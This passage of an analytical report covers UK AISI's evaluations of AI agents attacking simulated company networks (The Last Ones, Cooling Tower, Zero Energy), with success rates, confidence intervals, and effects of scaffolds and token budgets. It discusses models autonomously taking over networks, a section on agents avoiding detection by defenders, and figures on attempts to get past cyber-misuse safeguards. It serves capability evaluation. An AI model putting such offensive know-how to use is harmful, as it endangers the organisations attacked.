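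The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but people have to attempt them to establish how long they take. If three experts each attempted 20 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 2,400 hours, nearly as much as the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind Kwa and colleagues' entire paper. More time would be needed if any expert failed, and only about half of the attempts METR used on its longer tasks succeeded.

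### Estimates since May 2026

AISI appears not to have published a new cyber time horizon since May 2026, but it has made estimates for other skills. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites an AISI figure of 30 minutes for mathematics that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does without writing out its reasoning. The paper's own rough estimate of the 50% horizon, based on a broader set of tasks, is between eight minutes and an hour. The model was close to saturating those tasks, which is a common problem with such estimates.

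AISI's latest evidence on hacking comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In May it did not use them to estimate time horizons because it had only two. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published in December, describes a rapid advance since April, based on the networks that models can now break into. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The Romanian outlet CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that progress had also exceeded AISI's forecasts, which AISI kept raising during the year.

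These are judgements about direction, and they don't supply a doubling time to set against the 4.7 months.

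## Simulated networks with a built-in route

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack as a whole, moving from machine to machine. AISI builds its ranges from hosts (individual machines), services and vulnerabilities, and arranges them so that each stage of the attack makes the next possible. For example, an agent might find a password in a file on one machine, use it to log in to a second, and discover there that a third has a weakness. The agent gets no help, and missing one clue can end the attempt.

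### What a network tests that a puzzle does not

In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) explained why AISI was moving from puzzles to ranges. A typical puzzle runs on a few Linux containers, which are isolated environments that behave like separate computers. Each container can reach all the others over the network, so the agent can find every target with a quick scan.

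Firewalls can split a range's network into parts, and the agent can reach only one of them at first. It has to explore, and much of that work is tedious. Ghanem said puzzle designers leave it out because it bores human players, but thought it was probably one of the bottlenecks most worth measuring. The agent may also have to backtrack when something it learns in one part of the network is useful in another. A range can also contain red herrings, so the agent has to judge when to give up on a promising lead.

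Besides checking whether an agent finds a hidden string, testers can use a range to check whether it gets stolen data out of the network or, in a simulated industrial plant, takes control of the equipment.

Few of the ranges built before AISI's suited its purpose. Most train human security staff, and Ghanem said that these often allow only a narrow set of actions, chosen to demonstrate one weakness. Software can generate ranges automatically, but it is poor at scattering related clues across a network, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part. AISI instead designs its ranges by hand and runs them as virtual machines on powerful physical servers, which lets it include Windows machines and realistic firewalls. Few people have the skills to build a good range, and most of them are busy defending real networks. That may be why AISI still had only two ranges to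 report on in May 2026.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 hosts on four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The steps fall into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, according to a chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack…*.

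Cooling Tower covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models took longer to solve it than The Last Ones, which has far more steps, so a range with more steps isn't necessarily harder.

AISI's designers planted a route through each range, meaning a chain of weaknesses that leads from the agent's starting point to its goal. Because they know the route, they can count how many steps an agent completes and estimate how long a person would take. They also know that an agent that found no way through must have missed something, provided that they set the range up correctly. (After the July 2026 incident, in which some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed,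 AISI said it was adding checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route.)

The planted route also makes the task easier than a real attack. UK AISI and CAISI list it among the ways The Last Ones differs from real networks. Real networks have plenty of weaknesses, but nobody has made sure that they form a complete route. An attacker on a real network who has found nothing after a day may be right to stop, but stopping in The Last Ones is always a mistake because a route exists. An agent that solves the range has shown that it can find and follow a route when there is one, but not how often it would find one in a network whose owners had tried to close every route.

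The agent also starts with access to the network. Ghanem said AISI skipped the break-in because attackers have many ways to get that far, and it wanted to know what an agent could do next. A score on a range is therefore the probability of success given that the attacker is already inside. If an attacker could get into one company network in 20, and an agent could take over 60% of the networks it got into, the whole attack would succeed 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). At the time of the talk, the ranges had no simulated employees, so an agent could not trick someone inside the company into helping it.

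### Steps completed and networks solved

AISI first published range results in its December 2025 trends report, which covered the first three of nine "flags" in an unnamed range. The Last Ones also has nine milestones, so this may be the same range. Each flag took a sequence of actions to reach. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest of the three flags but rarely got the second or third. AISI scored each flag in isolation, so these low scores don't reflect the added difficulty of completing the flags in a row.

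In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones from start to finish. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

The average number of steps and the number of full solutions measure different things. Mythos Preview's three full solutions account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. About four fifths of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three attempts that Mythos Preview finished.

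The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model stops at step 31 in all ten attempts, while another solves the range three times and stops at step 10 in the other seven. The first model averages 31 steps but never solves the range, and the second averages only 16.6 steps but solves it three times. The second is more dangerous if the harm depends on taking over the whole network, but the first may be more dangerous if an intruder can do serious damage before that, for instance by stealing data halfway through.

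Real results have come close to such a reversal. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and solved the range once in ten attempts. Without the successful attempt, its average would have been about 15, slightly below that of Opus 4.6, which never solved the range.

The two measures together also hint at where attempts fail. If all 32 steps had been equally hard for Mythos Preview, it would have needed a success rate of about 96% at each step to finish 30% of its attempts (0.963^32 = 0.30), and it would have averaged about 18 steps. It actually averaged 22, which suggests that it got through the early steps more reliably and tended to get stuck later, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

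Neither measure shows why an agent got stuck. In July, AISI pointed out that an agent may lack the technical skill for a step or be unable to keep a long plan going. A new technique might solve the first problem, and better note-keeping the second. Telling them apart requires examining the record of what the agent did. Ghanem described using both human reviewers and automatic graders for this.

Cooling Tower shows why such a review matters. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to solve it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result is little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial part.

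### What ten attempts can establish

In May 2026, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, which made it the first model to complete both ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model that solves a range in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate well above or below 30%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One standard way to calculate it treats the attempts as independent and asks how surprising the result would be for each possible true rate p. The probability of exactly k successes in ten attempts is

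C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k).

The lower limit is the value of p at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing as well as it did or better. For three successes, this is about 7%. The upper limit is the value at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of doing as badly or worse, which is about 65%. The same method gives these intervals for the models with published results at the full budget of 100 million tokens:

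| Model | Solved The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

The result for Opus 5 dates from July 2026. *It was in the system card*, a post on the blog onyxdigital, quotes it from AISI's section of Anthropic's system card for the model. By then AISI was testing models on three ranges.

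AISI said that the newer version of Mythos Preview had stronger cyber results and that later versions of a model can noticeably change AISI's estimates. The scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence for this, though it may well be right. Together, the two versions solved the range in nine of 20 attempts. If chance alone had decided which attempts succeeded, the newer version would have had six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which the older one had not, and this adds some support.

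The larger difference in ability between Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview is very unlikely to be luck. Mythos Preview produced all six solutions in the two models' 20 combined attempts, which would happen only about 0.5% of the time if chance alone decided which attempts succeeded.

It is harder to say when models first became able to solve the range. Opus 4.5 had only five attempts at the full budget, and a model that solves the range one time in three would fail all five about 13% of the time. When AISI calls a model the first to solve a range, it means the first in AISI's attempts, and an earlier model might have solved it with more attempts.

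More attempts would settle most of these comparisons. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. A full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 40 would cost about $3,400, which is not much for a government institute. Newer models can cost more, but time may limit AISI more than money does. Ghanem said that AISI often has only a short time to test a model before its release.

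Ten attempts are enough for some purposes. A single full solution shows that a model can take over a network of this kind unaided. The success rate matters more for comparing models or estimating how many attacks would succeed.

The intervals also measure only how much results vary between repeated attempts on the same network. They don't show how the model would do on a network with a different layout or different weaknesses, so AISI treats comparisons based on its few ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons based on its much larger set of narrow tasks.

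A range can still reveal limits that the narrow tasks miss. Mythos Preview never failed the longest narrow tasks, but the newer version failed The Last Ones in four out of ten attempts, even with 40 times as many tokens. The range is longer than any of those tasks, which may partly explain the difference in results.

By July, The Last Ones was also becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI reported that four closed models had solved it, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. Opus 5 then performed about as well on it as Mythos 5, a stronger model in the same family as Mythos Preview. But in the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic judged the model's cyber capabilities to be below those of Mythos 5. If Anthropic was right, either the range was too easy to show the difference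 or ten attempts were too few.

### Networks without defenders

The two ranges had no active defenders to watch the network and respond to the attack. They also lacked defensive tools, such as software that detects and blocks suspicious behaviour on a machine. As in the self-contained puzzles, actions that would have set off an alarm on a real network had no consequences for the agent.

AISI had known about this gap since at least February 2025, when Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid monitoring was probably the first thing to check when assessing these risks, and that AISI wanted its ranges to include realistic defensive tools. The ranges used for the April and May 2026 results still had none.

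Even slight monitoring could make a large difference to an attack with this many steps. Suppose each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of detection, and the defenders stopped the attack once they detected it. The agent would get through undetected only 19% of the time (0.95^32). If it could otherwise solve the range in 60% of attempts, its success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would fall only to about 43%. The true chance of detection is unknown and would depend on how carefully the agent worked. An agent in an undefended range has no reason to be careful, so its behaviour there doesn't show how stealthy it could be if it tried.

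In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had gained access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The first finding still matters because criminals can choose the easiest targets and many organisations have poor security.

AISI also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for telling the best models apart or measuring trends, and said it would build hardened ones. The hardest of these so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no built-in route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

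## A hardened network with no built-in route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the first results from a cyber range whose designers did not build in an attack route. The designers tried to secure the network as a careful company would, but two OpenAI models still took control of its most sensitive part.

### What a score means without a planted route

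Without a planted route, an agent succeeds only if the network happens to contain a usable chain of weaknesses and the agent finds it. Across many networks, its success rate would be

s = e × f,

where e is the share of networks that contain a route and f is how often the agent finds one that exists. Planting a route makes e equal to 1, so the success rate measures only f.

An agent that succeeds on a network with no planted route has found a route that the people who built and checked the network missed. An attacker has to do the same against a well-run company, so this success is better evidence of a dangerous capability than a success on The Last Ones.

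Failures are harder to interpret, because the network may contain no route, and failures by a weak agent are poor evidence that it is secure. Suppose the designers think there is an even chance that their network contains a route. If an agent that finds existing routes on half of its attempts fails five times in a row, the chance that a route exists falls to about 3%. If the agent finds them on only one attempt in 20, five failures lower the chance only to 44%.

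A stronger model's success can clear up this uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which could have meant that the network had no way through. The two newer models found a way through, so Sol must have missed it.

Without a known route, designers have no list of steps to count, so Sol's score of zero could mean that it made no progress or that it stopped just short of the goal. They also can't estimate how long a human expert would need. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. AISI could now time people on the routes the models found, but following a known route is much quicker than discovering it.

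### The design of Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. SpecterOps also helped design and build AISI's earlier ranges, according to an AISI testimonial in the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the security architecture.

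Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, second-hand, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. Such a review can't guarantee that none exists, because reviewers can miss design flaws, builders can make mistakes implementing the design, and the network's commercial software may have undiscovered flaws.

The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Each has its own user accounts and permissions, so an intruder who takes over the corporate part doesn't automatically control the research part. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, which keeps their powerful accounts off ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and staff log in through a single central service.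 It also has endpoint protection, automatic defensive software that AISI's spring ranges lacked.

The agents' only objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network, and AISI gave them no hints about how to do it. They started with a connection to the network but no login details. To prove success, an agent had to submit the correct credential for the research administrator's account, so AISI could score each run without human judgement. AISI ran the tests without internet access, unlike the July evaluation in which agents had attacked outsiders. It also monitored the agents separately to make sure they stayed within the test.

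### Results and costs

Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that time, but the median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. It doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

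An attack of this kind is cheap. At the median price, 12 runs would cost about $2,000. A single run cost roughly twice as much as a full attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished that easier range.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. But models solved it the first time AISI used it, so it is already saturated for the strongest models. AISI can still compare them by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 36% of the time and 39% of the money that its predecessor did.

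The jump from no solutions to a perfect record probably exaggerates the difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. When a test has a single all-or-nothing goal, a moderate improvement can produce this jump if it gets a model past the one obstacle that had always stopped it. Tests with many separate tasks show improvement more gradually.

Irregular ran such tests on the same two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Like Zero Energy, FrontierCyber tests whether a model can find weaknesses that nobody planted.

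| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra scored about two to four times as high as Sol at every difficulty level where either succeeded. Both models scored higher on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty grades are only a rough guide to what models find difficult. But these results make it unlikely that the improvement on Zero Energy was specific to AISI's network. They also show that GPT-6 Astra, despite its perfect record on Zero Energy, still fails at most of the harder work on real systems.

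### What 12 solutions in 12 runs establish

A perfect record doesn't prove that a model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of p solves 12 independent runs in a row with probability p^12. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of solving all 12 runs. With 95% confidence, then, its true rate on this network is above 78%. (By the stricter standard used for The Last Ones, the lower limit would be 74%.)

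For GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 76%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the limit to 66%, but there is little reason to do so if the fault was unrelated to the model. The two models' success rates are statistically indistinguishable.

If Sol had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Even so, the gap between Sol and the newer models is far too large to be due to chance.

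As with the earlier ranges, these limits apply only to repeated attempts at one network. An organisation that wants to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its own network needs a different figure, the share of hardened networks that the model can break into, and for that the sample size is one. Even if Zero Energy were a random choice from all hardened company networks, one success there would show with 95% confidence only that the model can beat more than 5% of them. A thousand more runs on Zero Energy would hardly raise that limit. To raise it to 78%, AISI would have to test the model on 12 randomly chosen networks and see it beat every one.

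### Research during the attack

AISI reported that both the result and the two Astra models' approach were new to its ranges. The models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. When they lacked a suitable tool, they built one or repaired one that didn't work.

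Part of the reason may be that the earlier ranges didn't require such research. An agent could solve The Last Ones by noticing the clues the range's designers had left and applying known techniques, so it had little reason to experiment. An earlier model might have tried some original research on a network like Zero Energy. Sol had that opportunity and still failed, which suggests that models have become better at such research, whether or not they have become more inclined to attempt it.

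This ability matters because defenders rely heavily on fixing known weaknesses, which stops agents that can only apply known techniques but may not stop one that can do its own research. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in its "Critical" category for cyber capability, which OpenAI defines partly by the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets.

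### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI had meant the agents to start outside the protected network and break into its outward-facing machines first. A misconfigured router let them reach internal systems directly, although they still had no login details. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", in which an attacker already has a foothold. The error made the range easier, so the results don't show how often the models could have broken in from outside.

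The comparison with The Last Ones still holds, because agents started that range inside the network by design. The mistake also can't easily explain why the Astra models did better than Sol, which apparently had the same opportunity. The agents had to notice and exploit the faulty configuration to benefit from it, so it was a weakness that nobody had planted. Diario TI reports that AISI's own review had missed it. Specialists spent five months securing a small network and still made this mistake, so ordinary companies will make similar ones.

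**No security team.** The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system was watching the network or responding to alarms. This also made success easier, to a degree that depends partly on how long the attack lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5% chance each hour of detecting an intruder and ending the attack. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would escape detection 76% of the time, compared with 45% at that model's median time and 11% at GPT-6 Astra's median time. The two models had equally good records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra might do far better against a network with a security team. However, an agent that tried to be stealthy might have to work more slowly.

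Some real organisations would miss an intruder even with people watching. CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, described an exercise in which its specialists attacked a federal agency's network. They gained full control of the network's Windows systems, and the defenders did not detect them at any point in the first phase. Because Zero Energy has no security team, it is a poor guide to whether an attack would succeed against a well-monitored company, but perhaps not against a badly monitored one.

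AISI turned off Windows features that isolate sensitive information, such as stored login credentials, from the rest of the machine. These features did not work well in the simulation because it ran virtual machines inside other virtual machines. Turning them off can only have helped the agents, and the effect may have been significant because the goal was to obtain a credential. AISI would have to repeat the test with the features on to measure the effect.

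**Older software updates.** The systems had security updates only from before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This makes the range easier than a fully updated network. Even if the model had never heard of the flaws that the missing updates fix, it could have rediscovered one through its own research. But many companies are slow to install updates, so the range may not have been easier than a typical network in this respect.

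Zero Energy was a small network with no real users, no legacy systems, and no cloud services for checking identities or managing machines. AISI acknowledges that the lack of cloud services is unusual today. The network's small size gave the agents less to explore but also fewer weaknesses to find, so it could have made the task easier or harder.

The exercise that CISA described suggests how much the extra clutter of a real network can help an attacker. The specialists got into the Windows part by tricking people, found unprotected administrator credentials, and then reached an outside organisation through its links with the agency. Zero Energy had no staff to trick and no partner organisations. A larger and messier network might well be easier for an agent that is good at searching. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, so the results provide very little evidence about whether the models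 could break into such services.

A run ended in success when the agent obtained the administrator's credential. The agent didn't have to steal the research, keep its access for weeks or disrupt the company's work. Administrative control would make most of these easier, but each adds steps at which a real attack could fail, so complete attacks would succeed less often than these runs did.

AISI tested both models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the scores overstate what an ordinary user could do. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards on cyber misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. About one in 12 requests to Astra still got through, but an attacker would need the model to keep cooperating for hours, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers high-risk.

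**Limited elicitation.** Better scaffolds, larger budgets or help from a person could have improved the agents' performance. AISI had little time to work on improving it with GPT-6.2 Astra because it tested a pre-release version over only four days, from 10 to 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The agents also had no internet access, so unlike a real attacker, they couldn't look anything up or download tools.

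The Astra models already had perfect scores, but more elicitation might have made them faster or let them solve a harder network. It could have made more difference to Sol, which AISI thinks might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The test didn't measure how much any of the models could help a human attacker.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' general ability, since they completed every task in the range and might have solved more, but not of their success rate. Restoring the intended starting point, adding defenders and switching the missing protections back on would all make the network harder, and nobody knows how often the models would then succeed.

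### The planned redesign

AISI plans to correct the unintended access and test the agent separately from two starting positions, one outside the network and one with a foothold already inside. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI will also strengthen the isolation between parts of the network.

Separate starting positions will let AISI tell which part of an attack is difficult for a model. A model that succeeds in nearly every run from inside the network but rarely from outside would be most dangerous when used by someone who could buy or steal access. If a model did equally well from both positions, keeping intruders out would offer much less protection.

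The redesign will also make failures hard to interpret again. The known solutions may depend on the router mistake that AISI is about to correct, so if a model starts outside the new version and fails, it may have missed a route or there may have been none. AISI also plans to test models from other developers on Zero Energy. If it uses the new version, it will have to rerun the Astra models to compare the results fairly.

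## How computing budget and agent design change the score

The two Astra models might have solved Zero Energy faster with a better scaffold or a larger budget. Nearly every score AISI publishes has this uncertainty, because scores depend on the scaffold and the token budget as well as the model.

Let S(m, a, b) be the success rate of model m in scaffold a with token budget b. A test estimates S for one choice of a and b. The most the model could do is

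C(m) = the maximum of S(m, a, b) over all scaffolds a and budgets b.

A measured score is normally a lower limit on a model's capability, because nobody can try every scaffold and every budget. The AI Security Institute warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much they would gain from each extra unit of effort. This matters most for arguments that a model is unable to do something, because they depend on its capability being low, and a test only shows that its score was low.

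### Two weeks of work on a scaffold

AISI's trends report describes an experiment in which staff changed the scaffold but kept the model the same. They spent two weeks improving the agent built around one leading model, which AISI doesn't name. They changed the tool the agent used to run shell commands, added material on known attack patterns to its instructions, and restructured it for longer tasks. They then compared it with their previous best agent on cyber tasks, capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. The new agent had 15 attempts at each task and the old one had 10.

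The new scaffold raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens a non-optimised scaffold needed, so an agent that had needed 2.5 million tokens would now need about 325,000.

AISI's description leaves some doubt about the size of the gain. The main text reports an improvement on the "development set", but the chart's caption implies that AISI tuned the agent on a separate set of tasks. If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it used for tuning, the gain on new tasks was probably smaller. The experiment also covered only one model, and the same changes may not help other models.

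Scaffolds have made a large difference in software engineering too. On SWE-bench, a public set of software tasks, AISI compared the best model in a very simple scaffold with the best agent built outside AISI. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, new models in the simple scaffold didn't match the best agents built on the previous generation of models. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark is nearly saturated, or engineers haven't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

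A model can therefore become more capable after its release without any change to its weights, because somebody builds a better agent around it.

### What more tokens buy

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to use very large budgets. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes how this changed. ("Inference scaling" means improving results by letting a model do more computing while it works on a task.)

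AISI and Irregular each tested models released through November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action by the agent. No model can take in close to 50 million tokens at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of the record to make room for more work. Irregular used a similar method.

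The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also improved, but by less. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

S ≈ c + k log₂ b,

where c and k are constants for a given model and set of tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about k percentage points. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is 4.3 doublings, so if k were 4, the score would rise by about 17 points. A further 17 points would take a billion tokens. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

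A single attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens is affordable, costing AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Repeating attempts across many tasks is more expensive. At the average price, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and compared the time a person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly as t^α, where t is the human time and α is between 0.7 and 1.0. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which AISI rates at 20 hours of expert work,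 with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The relationship is loose, however. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in the narrow suite within 2.5 million tokens, although by this rule they should have needed several million or more. AISI notes the wide variation around the trend and expects that the trend may shift as models use tokens more efficiently.

### Whether the curves level off

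If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined results from seven benchmarks to see how often this happens. The cyber data came from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and from five models on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million.

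One long attempt gives a result for every smaller budget too. If an agent finds the flag after 8 million tokens, the attempt counts as a success at 10 million and a failure at 5 million. (This assumes that the agent would have worked in the same way under a tighter cap.) The researchers used these curves to estimate how fast each score was still rising at the end:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

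where B is the cap and y is the score in percentage points. The result, g, is the number of points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the recent trend continued. They treated a curve as level if g was below 1.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. But with five attempts at each of 71 tasks, only two late solutions among the 355 attempts would make g about 1.9, enough to count as improving. Some of the models may therefore have had little left to gain.

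On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it reached the limit of its ability early in the attack. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, probably because it had already completed a large share of the steps. Even one extra step in one of five runs would have put g above 1, so neither model can have made any progress in the second half of its budget. More tokens alone might not have helped Mythos Preview complete the attempts it failed.

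In April, AISI had reported that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably have improved further with more. The two findings concern different versions and only a few runs each. Some of AISI's April curves for other models are also harder to interpret because the number of runs drops partway along. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so a bend in its curve at that point could come from the change in sample rather than the extra tokens.

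Extra tokens helped much less in some other fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit from a typical 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On a set of difficult medical questions, models gained almost nothing beyond 16,000 tokens. Extra computing seems to help most when an agent can check its work and try again, as in hacking, where it can run an exploit and see whether it works. The test software also told agents whether they had completed the task, which is realistic where an attacker would know as well.

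An agent can also use its tokens on several short attempts instead of one long one. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, dividing 10 million tokens among ten attempts raised the chance of at least one success from 65.7% to 72.0%. Newer models gained less from this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues didn't run this comparison on the cyber tasks.

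*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives more support for fresh starts at very large budgets. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions worked better than using them in one long session or ten short ones. After the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than the logarithm of the tokens they spent. If hacking agents slow down in the same way, a single run of 100 million tokens may understate what an attacker could achieve by splitting those tokens across a few runs.

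### A fixed cap or a high one

METR (2026) suggests that a raw score at some reasonable budget is enough when extra spending barely changes scores. When extra spending raises scores a lot, as it clearly does on AISI's cyber tasks, the measure has to account for that spending.

AISI nevertheless keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens, along with a simple scaffold, so that its time horizons stay comparable and measurable.

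The drawback of the token cap is that it holds back newer models more than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways models improve: solving tasks that earlier models couldn't, solving tasks more consistently, and using fewer tokens per solution. Newer models improved in all three ways on the cyber tasks, and the first two gains were concentrated on harder tasks. A low cap hides much of the progress on hard tasks if they need more tokens than it allows.

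A higher token cap brings the score closer to the model's limit, but it can also saturate the test suite. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated that the leading models' 80% horizon was about two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. AISI obtained it with a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme estimates when the data contain few failures.

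The choice of token cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower cap, it would double every 2.9 months (4.7/1.6) at the higher cap, and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. At those rates, if the extra tokens multiply the horizon of today's leading models by seven, they would have multiplied the horizon of the leading models a year earlier by only about 2.4.

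Both rates can be correct because they measure different things. The rate at the lower cap shows how much more models can do with a small, fixed number of tokens. The rate at the higher cap is a better guide to what an attacker willing to spend more could do, and it includes models' growing ability to use long attempts.

Even 50 million tokens can be too few. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, according to Help Net Security. A cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of the model's 12 successes into failures.

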